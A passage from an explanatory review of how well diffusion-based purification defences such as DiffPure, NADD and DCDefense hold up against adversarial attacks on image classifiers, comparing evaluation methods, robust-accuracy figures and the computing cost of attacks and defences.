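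$$x_{s} = \operatorname{clip}\left(x_{s-1} - \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{rec}(x_{s-1})\right)\right)$$

The best version also fine-tunes the model with a classification loss, which raises robust accuracy from 50.57% to 62.13%.

Dou and colleagues tested it with exact gradients, but the sign function in this formula has a derivative of zero everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Apart from clipping, the exact gradient of each cleaning step is therefore the identity. Unless the attack replaced the sign with a smooth function, it was in effect BPDA, which greatly overstated the robustness of DiffPure and the energy-based purifier. Repeating the test with a smooth replacement would show how much of the 62.13% remains.

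*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure. To stop the diffusion model from generating a different image, it pulls the early denoising steps towards a point close to the input image. The pull has to stop before denoising ends, because otherwise the purifier rebuilds the attacker's perturbation and robust accuracy falls almost to zero. NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so the evaluation could compute gradients through all of them.

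NADD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 59.52% under PGD with EOT but 71.09% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that Dou and colleagues say tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report only the AutoAttack result, 44.23% at 4/255, and PGD with EOT might well lower that accuracy too. The adversarially trained classifiers in their CIFAR-10 comparison score 65% to 66% under PGD, so NADD narrows the gap with adversarial training but is still less robust.

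Pei, Lyu and colleagues introduced DCDefense, one of the purifiers in the transfer test, in *Divide and Conquer* (2025). It adds more noise to the regions that the classifier's activations mark as important and less to the rest. Pei and colleagues evaluated it on CIFAR-10 with 200-step PGD and EOT, but they took the gradients from the surrogate process, which gave weaker attacks on DiffPure than exact gradients did. PGDTransfer fooled DCDefense on 69.6% of images at 4/255, slightly more than it did DiffPure, without using any information about how DCDefense distributes its noise. Wang and colleagues chose the noise levels for that test, so DCDefense might do better with other settings.

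The computing time these attacks need hinders researchers more than attackers. Testing DiffPure on 510 images with MEFA took nine days on a workstation with three modest graphics cards. But an attacker may need only one image, and Du and colleagues put the time at 18 minutes per image. PGDTransfer takes 2.3 minutes. The defender has to spend time purifying every image, harmless or not. On a high-end graphics card, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image for DiffPure and 1.08 for NADD.

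Diffusion purification is more effective against smaller perturbations. PGDTransfer fools the DiffPure system on 97.8% of images at 8/255 but only 63.6% at 4/255. Du and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the perturbation's total length limited to 0.5, less than a third of the length that 8/255 allows. With exact gradients and 50-run scoring, the purified classifier labelled 77.65% of images correctly.
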